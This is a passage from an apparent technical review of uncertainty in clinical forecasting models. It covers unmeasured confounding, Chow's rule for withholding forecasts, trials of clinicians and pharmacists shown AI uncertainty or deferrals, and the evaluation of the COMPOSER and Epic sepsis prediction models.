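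That result conflicts with the tests by Jesson and colleagues, where dropout succeeded on a single treatment decision. Developers should therefore not assume that an uncertainty estimate that works for one decision will work for a sequence. The intervals could also have good coverage on average but poor coverage for rarely used treatments. All the numerical comparisons come from simulations, because real records never contain the outcome of a treatment the patient did not get.

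### Treatments in medical world models

A medical world model simulates how a patient's state changes under different treatments. *Medical world models* defines the core of such a model as p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), the distribution of the next state given the current state and the treatment. It warns that a model can generate realistic futures without learning how treatments change them. Generative event models trained on usual care may have the same problem when someone inserts a treatment into the simulated record.

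A medical world model accepts any treatment it can encode, including one that similar patients never received. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes CLARITY and MeWM, which already compare candidate treatments, and Brain-WM, which predicts both the treatment sequence and later scans of a brain tumour. Of the 1,455 records screened for the review, 14 studies met its strict definition of a medical world model. Most current work is retrospective, specific to one task or preclinical. Fan and colleagues call for causal grounding, calibrated uncertainty over whole trajectories and prospective trials. They also warn that realistic simulation makes it easier to produce forecasts that look plausible but are clinically invalid.

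Feng and colleagues explicitly recommend overlap checks, and abstention when the evidence is insufficient. These reviews set requirements but do not test overlap. A developer could run a basic test by removing from the training data all patients of one kind who received a certain treatment, then using the model to simulate that treatment for them. Comparing the simulations with the patients' real outcomes would show how large the errors are and whether the model's uncertainty grew to match.

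### When doctors act on facts outside the record

A comparison of treated and untreated patients can be unfair even when overlap is good, meaning that many patients with similar records received each option. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, and half of them received a drug that has no effect. Half of the 1,000 are frail, which doctors can see but do not record. Frail patients have a 60% risk of death and the others 20%. If doctors gave the drug to 100 of the 500 frail patients and 400 of the 500 others, the expected death rate is 28% with the drug and 52% without it, so the drug wrongly appears to save lives.

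| | Frail | Not frail | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 100 | 400 | 140 | 28% |
| No drug | 400 | 100 | 260 | 52% |

The useless drug appears to cut mortality by 24 percentage points. This error comes from unmeasured confounding, in which something missing from the data influences both the treatment and the outcome. Feng and colleagues give unrecorded impressions of frailty and families' wishes as typical causes.

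None of the remedies for poor overlap would detect it. Every patient has an estimated 50% probability of treatment, which is ideal for overlap and puts them all well inside the overlap region. Models fitted to these data would also agree closely. The 95% interval for the apparent benefit runs from about 18 to 30 points, and adding more patients of the same kind would narrow it around the wrong answer. Jesson and colleagues and Hess and colleagues both assume that the records contain every such influence. According to Gottesman and colleagues, no statistical check can confirm this, so researchers have to ask clinicians what they consider when choosing a treatment.

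Recording more of those reasons reduces confounding but can worsen overlap. If the hospital starts to record frailty, the developer can compare treated frail patients with untreated frail patients and find that the drug does nothing, although only 100 frail patients received it. If doctors had never given the drug to frail patients, recording frailty would instead show that the data contain no evidence about its effect on them.

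## Showing uncertainty to clinicians or withholding the forecast

A developer can attach information to each forecast, such as an interval, a novelty score and the number of similar patients who received the treatment, but the doctor may have less than a minute to look at it. Someone therefore has to decide what the screen shows when a forecast is unreliable.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% risk of sepsis, and the ward starts antibiotics at 20%. The screen could add an interval. A range of 25% to 35% supports antibiotics because all of it is above the threshold, while a range of 5% to 70% leaves the decision unclear. The screen could replace the number with a verbal category such as "probable" or "unsure", which is quicker to read but doesn't show the cut-offs between categories. It could keep the number and warn that the training data contain few similar patients, though the doctor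 may still act on the 30%. Or it could show no forecast, which might prevent a mistake but might also withhold useful information.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule for withholding comes from C. K. Chow's work in the 1950s on machines that read printed characters. A system should withhold its output when even the best action based on it has a higher expected loss than referring the case to a person:

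withhold if min_a E[ L(a, Y) | x ] > c

Here L(a, Y) is the harm done by action a when the outcome is Y, x is the patient's record, and c is the harm done by a referral. Suppose missing a case of sepsis does 10 units of harm, giving unneeded antibiotics does 1, and a referral does 0.5 through delay and use of the doctor's time.

| Predicted risk | Expected loss without antibiotics | Expected loss with antibiotics | Chow's rule |
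|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.98 | Show, no antibiotics |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.90 | Withhold |
| 30% | 3.00 | 0.70 | Withhold |
| 60% | 6.00 | 0.40 | Show, antibiotics |

With these costs, the system withholds every forecast between 5% and 50%. If a referral cost more than 0.91, it would never withhold one.

Chow's rule works only if the risk it uses is accurate. A clinician might be deciding whether to limit treatment for a patient with a lactate of 10. If limiting treatment has a loss of 10 when the patient would have survived, and continuing it has a loss of 1 when the patient dies anyway, Model A's 99.8% risk of death gives limiting treatment an expected loss of 0.02, so the system shows the forecast. At the 79% mortality that Rezar and colleagues observed, limiting treatment has an expected loss of 2.1 and continuing it 0.79, so the system should have withheld the forecast. The rule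 withholds forecasts that leave a decision in doubt, but it lets through confident forecasts for unfamiliar patients unless the developer first corrects the risk for epistemic uncertainty.

The rule also assumes that the loss from a referral is known. In practice, developers assume that a doctor who gets no forecast decides exactly as she would have if the hospital had never installed the model. Experiments can test this assumption.

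### Fewer forecasts, fewer errors

Withholding more forecasts usually lowers the error rate among those that remain. Researchers call the share of patients who still get a forecast "coverage", which is different from the coverage of a prediction interval. If the predicted risks are right, withholding the forecasts with the highest expected loss gives the lowest possible loss at any given coverage.

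*Psychosis Prognosis Predictor* (Van Opstal, Kia and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this trade-off with a neural network that forecasts whether people with a first episode of psychosis will be in remission after four or ten weeks of treatment. The data came from 446 patients at 27 sites in Europe and Israel. The network runs repeatedly with dropout to produce a range of probabilities for each patient. Rules then combine the predicted probability with the best and worst cases to choose one of seven categories, from "definite no-remission" through "unsure" to "definite remission". Depending on the uncertainty, a predicted probability of 100% can become anything from 60% to 100%.

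A psychiatrist can decide which categories to use. The table gives the median results for symptomatic remission across six forecasting tasks, which differ in the date of the outcome and the amount of earlier data.

| Forecasts used | Patients with a forecast | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All, ignoring uncertainty | 100% | 61% |
| All except "unsure" | 90% | 67% |
| Only "probable" and "definite" | 48% | 86% |
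| Only "definite" | 16% | 95% |

Among 100 patients, the strictest choice reduces wrong forecasts from 39 to about one, but also reduces right ones from 61 to 15. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well psychiatrists do for the other 84 patients without a forecast, which the study did not measure.

The accuracy gain in the first step looks too large. For forecasts at four weeks from the initial data alone, accuracy was 65% for all 371 patients and 70% for the 88% left after dropping the "unsure" category. These figures imply that only about 13 of the 45 dropped forecasts were right, although guessing between two outcomes should get about half right. The other five tasks show the same pattern. One possible reason is that the first row of the table uses the raw probabilities and the others use the adjusted ones, so the adjustment may have moved some forecasts to the other side of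 50%. In that case, part of the gain comes from the adjustment and would not require withholding forecasts.

The accuracies also come from tests in which the training and test data could include patients from the same sites. When van Opstal and colleagues held out whole sites for testing, the AUROC for this task fell from 0.70 to 0.66. The ten-week forecasts covered only 72 patients, so their "definite" categories contained about 11 to 15 people.

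When a trajectory model's forecast is "unsure", the doctor can sometimes wait for more data. Adding data from the first week of treatment raised the share of patients with a "probable" or "definite" four-week forecast from 48% to 53%, and accuracy was almost unchanged at 87%.

### Labels that seem to confirm themselves

No clinicians used the seven categories in that study, but an experiment with a simpler pair of labels gives some reason for caution. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each patient's outcome immediately after deciding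 whether to treat.

They gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct answer was 50 for both. Their own choices had made the labels look right, because giving the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients meant that about 19 of 30 would recover, compared with 14 of 30 in the other group.

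The physicians had no information about the patients except the label, so following it at first was reasonable. The experiment had no "unsure" label and no group that saw numbers, so it cannot show that words mislead more than percentages do. The result still matters for trajectory models, where the outcome comes days or weeks after the forecast and treatment in between can affect that outcome. If physicians do not correct a wrong label after seeing 60 outcomes with no delay, a hospital should not rely on them to notice that a forecasting category is wrong.

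### When the model defers to the clinician

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether clinicians who get no prediction behave as if there were no AI (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2026). They recruited 259 clinicians in nine American states and gave each nine cases, drawn from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them. The clinicians judged how likely each cause was and decided whether to give its standard treatment.

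All the clinicians did the first three cases without AI. In the other six, 125 clinicians saw a model's score for each of the three diagnoses. Another 134 saw the same scores, except that where the model was likely to mislead them, they were shown the message "the model defers to you" instead. This second group first had to confirm that a diagnosis could be either present or absent when the model deferred, and that they should make their own assessment.

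The table covers only the diagnoses on which the model was mostly wrong.

| | No AI | Misleading predictions shown | Misleading predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnoses missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |

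Withholding the misleading predictions brought diagnostic accuracy almost back to where it had been without AI and eliminated the extra unneeded treatments. But clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the misleading predictions, and 35% more than without AI. The share of missed diagnoses was also 18% higher than without AI, and treatment accuracy dropped from 62% to 55%, but neither difference was statistically significant.

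Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Despite the instructions, clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the patient did not have the condition. Or the diagnoses with a visible score may have come to mind more easily than the one without. The harm could be serious, because delaying treatment for a severe infection may be more dangerous than giving unneeded antibiotics.

Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness could have made them miss more treatments in the later cases with AI. But for the diagnoses where the model was mostly right, they missed fewer treatments with AI (11% to 13%, compared with 15% without it), which makes tiredness a less convincing explanation.

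Experience with such tools may help. When the model deferred, the share of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those with experience. This analysis was exploratory and had no significance tests, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. A hospital could reasonably train its staff on what a deferral means, but nobody has shown that this would prevent the additional missed treatments.

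### How good a detector has to be

The experiment tested clinicians rather than a detector. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and deliberately included some correct ones, about 11% of the total. A real detector has no access to the true diagnoses, so it will withhold many more correct predictions.

The results allow a rough estimate of how accurate it would have to be. Compared with working alone, clinicians' treatment accuracy was 5 points higher where the predictions were mostly right (81% against 76%), 12 points lower where they were mostly wrong, and 7 points lower when the model deferred. Suppose these effects applied to every prediction, and a share q of the predictions that a detector flags are wrong. Withholding them is then better than showing them if

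5(1 − q) − 12q < −7

which means that more than 71% of them have to be wrong. If clinicians treated a deferral as if there were no AI, the right-hand side would be zero and 29% would be enough. The same calculation for diagnostic accuracy gives 44% instead of 71%, because deferral lowered that accuracy by only 1 point.

These thresholds are very approximate. The 7-point drop could be due to chance, the correct predictions were for easier diagnoses, and accuracy counts a missed treatment and an unneeded one equally. But the thresholds show how much clinicians' reaction to a deferral matters. Even the novelty detector described earlier, with an AUROC of 0.99, was right about only 28% of the patients it flagged when 2% of patients were unfamiliar, and some forecasts for unfamiliar patients are good. If deferrals lead to worse decisions, a hospital should withhold forecasts only for patients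 the detector flags with high confidence.

How a system communicates a deferral is also a design choice. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied people working with an AI system on a wildlife conservation task. They varied whether people learned that the system had deferred and whether they saw its prediction, and found that each separately had a significant effect on human performance. Choosing the right combination raised overall accuracy. In that task, people saw either everything from the AI or nothing, so a clinician who sees two scores and one deferral may react differently.

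### Pharmacists who saw the AI's uncertainty

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the other approach, which is to show the output together with its uncertainty. Thirty American pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each bottle. Every pharmacist checked 100 bottles without AI and 100 with it. For 15 of them, the AI showed only whether the pill's imprint, color, shape and score line matched. The other 15 also saw a histogram of 50 probabilities, produced by running each image through the network 50 times with dropout. A tall green peak meant that the runs agreed.

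The AI's real accuracy was 98.5%, but the team selected images to lower it to 79% so that pharmacists would encounter enough mistakes.

| Situation | Bottles per pharmacist | Correct without AI | Correct with plain AI | Correct with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drug, AI approves | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI rejects | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong drug, AI rejects | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
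| Wrong drug, AI approves | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All | 100 | 91.3% | 93.1% to 94.2%, see below | |

Overall accuracy was 94.2% with the plain AI and 93.1% with the histogram.

The histogram group did better in three of the four situations and worse in the most common one, where the AI approved the right drug.

The evidence is thinnest for the most alarming situation, in which the AI approves a wrong drug. Each group had 15 pharmacists, who each saw two such bottles. The histogram group's 83.3% is therefore 25 correct decisions out of 30, only two more than the other group's 23 (76.7%). The evidence is stronger for bottles that the AI wrongly rejected, with 240 decisions in each group, but both groups did worse on these than pharmacists without AI.

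The histogram seems to have made pharmacists more cautious. They rejected more bottles whether the AI was right or wrong, so the benefit depends on how many bottles contain the wrong drug. Lester and colleagues cite an error rate of 1.5% and an average of 1,215 prescriptions a week in a community pharmacy. At those rates, if pharmacists behaved as they did in the trial and the AI had its real accuracy, the histogram would lead to about 60 more needless rejections a week than the plain AI and catch just under one more wrong drug. Lester and colleagues consider the extra checks acceptable for the sake of safety, which is reasonable when a check means looking at the pills again, but less reasonable when it means another blood test or a night in intensive care.

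In one of two companion papers on the same pharmacists, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked their eyes with webcams. Pharmacists with the histogram spent a median of 0.92 seconds looking at the photograph of the filled bottle, compared with 0.80 seconds for those with the plain AI. In half of the trials with the histogram, they looked at it last before deciding. Tsai and colleagues conclude that the histogram may be too complex for such a simple task, and favor the plain display.

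Lester and colleagues, however, found that the histogram group decided 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster, depending on the situation. Both results can be true, since a pharmacist can look longer at the bottle and still finish sooner. But the histogram group was about seven years younger on average, and with 15 people in each group, age or individual habits could explain much of the difference in speed.

In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) found that the histogram increased pharmacists' overall trust in the AI. Yet with it, they more often overruled the AI when it had correctly approved a bottle. A hospital therefore can't tell whether a display improves its doctors' decisions by asking them whether they trust it.

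### A planned trial of intervals

Neither experiment tested the interval that statisticians usually recommend. A trial registered by the University of California, San Francisco, *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems* (NCT07457840), would test it. The trial will give 100 clinicians eight invented cases of chest pain or breathlessness. They will first estimate the probability of five diagnoses from the patient's history, then see an AI estimate and revise their own. Half of the AI estimates will be deliberately misleading, and half will come with a 95% interval. The registry still listed the trial as not yet recruiting in May 2026, and no results have appeared.

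The main analysis will average the effect of intervals over accurate and misleading estimates. For unfamiliar patients, it matters more whether intervals help when the estimate is misleading. A secondary analysis will examine this, but 100 participants may be too few to answer it. The answer will also depend on how wide the intervals around misleading estimates are. A narrow interval around a wrong number, like model A's range of 99.5% to 99.9%, could make matters worse.

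The trial also varies how the AI's estimate is combined with the clinician's own. In half of the cases, the software updates the clinician's first estimate instead of showing a separate probability. This addresses a problem that Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found among professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The radiologists did not perform better on average when they saw AI predictions, because they gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew.

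The second mistake is easy to make with a trajectory model. Suppose 20% of a unit's patients develop sepsis, and a high lactate raises a patient's risk to 50%. The doctor and the model both use the lactate, and both estimate the risk at 50%. If the doctor treats the model's estimate as independent confirmation, the lactate is counted twice. Counting it once raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, and counting it again raises them to 4:1, which is a risk of 80%. The correct answer is still 50%. An interval around the model's 50% would not reveal the mistake, because it doesn't show which facts the doctor and the model share.

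### From diagnosis and pill checking to forecasting

All of these experiments used simulated decisions, and in most of them participants judged something that was already true. A pharmacist who doubts the AI can look at the pill again, and a doctor who doubts a diagnosis can examine the patient or order a test. But a doctor who doubts a forecast of kidney injury in two days can't check for the injury yet. She can repeat the creatinine test or wait, but waiting may delay treatment until it no longer helps. Showing uncertainty is therefore probably less useful for forecasts, unless the display also includes a suggested response.

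Patients who are unfamiliar to a model may still be familiar to the doctor. In the study of respiratory failure, the model was wrong about patients with common diseases whom hospital doctors treat all the time. Other patients may be unfamiliar to both the model and the doctor, whose unaided judgment is then worse than usual. This raises the penalty for a referral in Chow's rule, but it does not make the forecast more reliable.

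The finding about missed treatments probably applies to forecasting too, and the problem may be worse there. Many forecasting systems alert clinicians only when the risk is high, so a withheld forecast can look like a low risk. COMPOSER avoids this ambiguity by labeling such cases "indeterminate", but the clinicians in the deferral experiment also had an explicit message and still missed more treatments. A trajectory model also updates its forecasts, so if a patient's risk rises from 10% to 25% and the model then withholds the next forecast, the doctor could easily mistake the end of the warnings for an improvement. Showing the time and value of the last supported forecast might prevent this, though that value may itself be out of date.

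None of these experiments compared a forecast with a warning to the same forecast without one, although a warning is probably the easiest option for a hospital to introduce. The case for a warning is plausible but untested. A warning lets the doctor see a forecast that may be good, whereas a deferral leaves a gap that the doctor might read as reassurance. However, clinicians in the deferral study followed misleading scores often enough to lower their treatment accuracy by 12 points, and a short note may not stop them from doing so.

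### Who goes without a forecast

Abstention can also affect some groups of patients more than others. The Stanford AI Lab describes the usual method, in which a classifier abstains when it isn't confident enough in any answer. This raises average accuracy, but the lab's theoretical results suggest that it rarely removes differences in accuracy between groups.

Suppose that, of 1,000 patients, 900 belong to a group that is common in the training data and 100 to a group that is rare in it. Most wrong forecasts for the common group have low confidence, but for the rare group the model often makes confident extrapolations that are wrong.

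| | Common group | Rare group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong forecasts if the system shows all | 90 (10%) | 30 (30%) |
| Forecasts withheld for low confidence | 90 | 20 |
| Wrong forecasts among those withheld | 54 | 6 |
| Wrong forecasts among those shown | 36 of 810 (4.4%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |

The overall error rate falls from 12% to 6.7%, but patients in the rare group lose their forecasts twice as often as the others, and the forecasts they still get are no more accurate than before.

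A novelty score could have the opposite effect. If it flagged the whole rare group, nobody in that group would get a wrong forecast, but 70 patients would lose a correct one. It could also miss the group entirely, as most of the uncertainty estimates did when Ulmer and colleagues left patients of a given sex or ethnicity out of the training data. The average error rate doesn't show which will happen, so developers should report, for each group, the share of patients without a forecast and the error rate among the rest.

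If clinicians undertreat patients whose forecasts are withheld, the group with more withheld forecasts will bear more of the harm. A hospital can check for this by comparing how often similarly ill patients in each group receive needed treatment with and without a forecast. Where the gap is large, collecting more data from the under-represented group is a better remedy than adjusting the threshold, because it reduces the number of forecasts the system has to withhold.

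## Whether flagging unfamiliar patients improves outcomes

Only outcomes from real wards can show whether withholding forecasts for unfamiliar patients does more good than harm. COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, withholds such forecasts. Its developers have compared deaths before and after two emergency departments began using it.

### COMPOSER's rejection rule

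Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe a model that forecasts every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next 4 to 48 hours. It uses 40 variables, mostly vital signs and laboratory results. The software first shrinks each measurement according to its age, multiplying the standardised value by

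2 × [1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−α²δ/24))]

where δ is the number of hours since the measurement and the network learns α for each variable. A fresh measurement keeps its full value. With α = 1, a measurement from 24 hours ago keeps 54%, so a lactate four standard deviations above average enters the network as 2.2. This lets the network allow for old values without learning how often each hospital measures them, but it also moves old extreme values towards the training average, much as filling in missing values does.

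A neural network then encodes the record as a shorter list of numbers, H. COMPOSER compares this list with two stored sets of M encoded training records, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each record i in a set, including the new one, it computes

η_i = − Σ_{j≠i} (H_i · H_j) / (‖H_i‖ ‖H_j‖)

Each term in the sum is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A high η therefore marks a record that is unlike the others. The new patient's p-value for that set is the share of stored records that are at least as unusual:

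p = (number of stored records with η_i ≥ η_new) / M

COMPOSER compares each new patient with a set of septic records and a set of non-septic records. The p-value for each set is the share of its records that are at least as unusual as the patient. If both p-values are at most 0.05, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no forecast. For example, if 30 of 1,000 septic records and 40 of 1,000 non-septic records are at least as unusual as the patient, the p-values are 0.03 and 0.04, and COMPOSER rejects the case. If the non-septic count were 200, that p-value would be 0.20 and the patient would get a forecast.

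Cosine similarity depends on the ratios between the numbers in a list, not on their overall size. The lists (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a similarity of 1, so if a more extreme illness made every number in the encoded record ten times larger, the p-values would not change. The rule is therefore better suited to detecting new combinations than more extreme versions of familiar patterns, provided the encoder preserves what is new about those combinations.

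### What the rule treats as familiar

Shashikumar and colleagues selected the stored records from the training data by how many values were missing and how large the model's error was. They chose the cut-offs that gave the highest F2 score, a measure that penalises missed cases of sepsis more than false alarms. The error cut-off could exclude a training patient without sepsis whose predicted risk was high, which would make COMPOSER more likely to reject similar new patients.

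The rejection rates suggest that this selection matters a great deal. If the stored non-septic records were a random sample, a new non-septic record from the same hospital would have a p-value of 0.05 or less about 5% of the time, and the rule would reject even fewer because it requires two low p-values. Instead, it rejected 24.6% to 27.8% of non-septic hourly windows in the intensive care cohorts and 13.6% to 16.1% in the emergency department cohorts. Both ranges include held-out patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, so a change of population cannot explain them.

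"Indeterminate" therefore means roughly "unlike the training cases that had enough data and an accurate forecast". That may be more useful to a hospital than a flag for unfamiliarity alone, because the hospital mainly wants to know when a forecast is likely to be wrong. But it also makes COMPOSER's results only indirect evidence about the novelty scores described earlier.

### Results on past records

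Shashikumar and colleagues trained and tested COMPOSER on the records of 515,720 patients from San Diego and from Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. All the training data came from San Diego. Across more than 6 million hourly windows, COMPOSER labeled roughly 20% of the non-septic windows and 8% of the septic ones indeterminate. In the median cohort, it labeled every septic window indeterminate for only 1.1% of patients with sepsis.

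The table compares COMPOSER at Emory with a plain two-layer neural network.

| | Intensive care, COMPOSER | Intensive care, plain network | Emergency department, COMPOSER | Emergency department, plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.043 | 0.296 | 0.038 | 0.172 |
| AUROC | 0.925 | 0.910 | 0.938 | 0.910 |
| Alarms that were right | 24.3% | 23.0% | 13.4% | 13.0% |

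False alarms were 86% lower in intensive care and 78% lower in the emergency department. In a 20-bed intensive care unit, that is a drop from about six false alarms an hour to fewer than one.

The rejection rule cannot be credited with all of the improvement, because the plain network also lacked COMPOSER's adjustment for the age of each measurement. A fair test of the rule would compare COMPOSER with and without it.

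The size of the reduction is also uncertain because the published figures for the plain network are inconsistent. In 1,000 patient-hours of intensive care, about 30 of them septic, the network produced 296 false alarms. Even if it had also sounded a correct alarm in every septic hour, only 9% of its alarms would have been correct, but the published figure is 23%. The false-alarm count and the published percentage must be based on different ways of counting alarms.

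Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggest grouping indeterminate cases by risk score and amount of missing data, so that each group could prompt a specific response, such as ordering more laboratory tests. They also propose retraining the model when the share of indeterminate cases rises.

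### Mortality before and after

The two San Diego emergency departments turned on COMPOSER in December 2022. When a patient's predicted risk exceeded a threshold, the nurse who opened the patient's chart saw an alert. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,152 patients with sepsis from the five months after COMPOSER was turned on with 5,065 from the 23 months before.

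In-hospital mortality after the launch was 9.5%. A time-series model estimated that it would have been 11.4% without COMPOSER, which is a reduction of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 fewer deaths. Clinicians gave 53.4% of patients the full set of recommended early sepsis care, compared with an expected 48.4%.

The estimated fall in mortality depends heavily on the time-series model. Observed mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the simple difference is only 0.8 points, with an interval from about −1.1 to 2.7. The other 1.1 points come from the model's estimate that mortality would otherwise have risen. Some rise is plausible, because the five months ran from December to April and patients with sepsis tend to do worse in winter. But the model had fewer than two full years of earlier data for estimating the seasonal pattern, and those data covered much of the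 COVID-19 pandemic.

The definition of sepsis could also explain the fall in mortality. A patient counted as septic only if staff took a blood culture and gave antibiotics for at least four days, and the alert encourages both. If it led staff to test and treat milder cases, mortality among "septic" patients would fall even if the alert saved no lives. The departments recorded 7.2 septic patients a day before the launch and 7.9 a day afterwards, or about 110 more over the five months than at the earlier rate. If those 110 were all mild cases who survived, mortality among the rest was 10.5%, about the same as before. Winter infections or busier departments could also account for the extra patients. Median lactate and organ failure scores at the onset of sepsis did not change, which is some evidence against a large shift towards milder cases.

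A significant fall appeared at only one of the two sites, a hospital that serves many poor and uninsured patients. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, suggest that patients at the other hospital, a specialist referral centre, may have had other illnesses that limited the benefit of earlier treatment. They also warn that staff may have followed the alerts more closely because they knew someone was watching, and that this may not last. Nurses left only 5.9% of alerts unacknowledged, which Kwong and colleagues attribute partly to the hospital's efforts to involve them. A hospital without the same staff support and computing infrastructure might see a smaller effect.

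Boussina and colleagues suggest earlier antibiotics as a likely mechanism. In an example from their regression, an 80-year-old man would receive antibiotics 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse answered the alert by promising to notify a doctor immediately, and after 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. However, nurses presumably notified doctors about the patients who looked most ill, who would probably have received antibiotics sooner anyway.

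Even if COMPOSER did save lives, the study cannot show that withholding forecasts contributed, because no group of patients received the same alerts without the rejection rule. The fall in mortality could come from earlier warnings, greater awareness of sepsis among staff or fewer false alarms. The alert fired only when a score was above the threshold, so nurses would have seen no alert for an indeterminate case, just as for a low-risk one. The rule apparently filtered alarms without warning nurses that a patient was unfamiliar.

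Other before-and-after studies have the same weakness. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) used the records of 718,000 patients to study sepsis screening in English hospital groups. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after screening began, but after adjustment for existing trends, the fall was significant in only two of the three groups that had introduced screening tools. *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index* (Healthcare Innovation, 2026) describes a larger drop in another non-randomised study, in which mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after 11 New Jersey hospitals introduced a general early-warning system.

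### The 2025 version and its uncertain cases

Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) extended COMPOSER in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*. COMPOSER-LLM sends uncertain cases to a language model that searches the doctors' notes for about 51 signs and symptoms. A separate calculation uses the findings to rank 19 possible conditions, including sepsis and illnesses that resemble it. The system issues an alert if severe sepsis ranks in the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

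"Uncertain" here means a risk score between 0.5 and 0.75, close to the alarm threshold, not that the patient is unlike the training data. An unfamiliar patient with a score of 0.95 triggers an alert without any check of the notes, unless the older rejection rule has already removed the case. The extension therefore addresses borderline forecasts, as Chow's rule does, and leaves confident extrapolation to the older rejection rule.

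On past records, the share of alerts that were right rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while the share of septic patients detected barely changed (72.9% and 72.1%). But the scoring favored the new system. If a patient had sepsis, an alert counted as right when sepsis was among the top five conditions. If the patient didn't, the alert counted as wrong only when sepsis was ranked first, so it could go uncounted when sepsis was ranked second to fifth.

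The system did about equally well on 754 new patients in May and June 2024, when 58.2% of alerts were right. Staff never saw these alerts, so the test provides no evidence about whether alerts improve patient outcomes.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic, the company behind the Comet models, also supplied hundreds of hospitals with a sepsis model that scored every patient every 15 minutes. Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

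The AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the septic patients (1,709). Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Later evaluations elsewhere gave similar results on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies covering 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals.

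Hidden extrapolation to unfamiliar patients may explain why the model, trained at three health systems, failed at a fourth, but the validation does not rule out several other explanations.

A model can do worse when it is tested against a different definition of sepsis, even if the patients haven't changed. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the validation team said that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, while the team used a different definition of its onset.

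Measured accuracy also depends on when the predictions are made. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the analysis included predictions from the whole stay, but much of this accuracy came from predictions made after staff had begun to test or treat for sepsis, when a warning is of little use. The way researchers score alarms also affects the result. Shashikumar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.889 for Epic's alerts in San Diego intensive care, counting alarms up to 48 hours ahead as correct and silencing repeats for six hours.

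A comparison of hospitals provides the explanation closest to extrapolation. The university's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Some of these patients may have been rare in the training data, or they may be harder to predict because many have abnormal results for reasons other than sepsis. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to score patients' novelty against Epic's training data, then compare errors between familiar and unfamiliar patients with similar predicted risks.

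The Michigan result is good evidence that a hospital cannot rely on the developer's accuracy figures, whatever caused the failure, but it does not show that a rejection rule would have fixed the problem. If the model had learned to recognise doctors' suspicions, it would also have failed to give early warnings for familiar patients, and a novelty score would not have flagged those patients.

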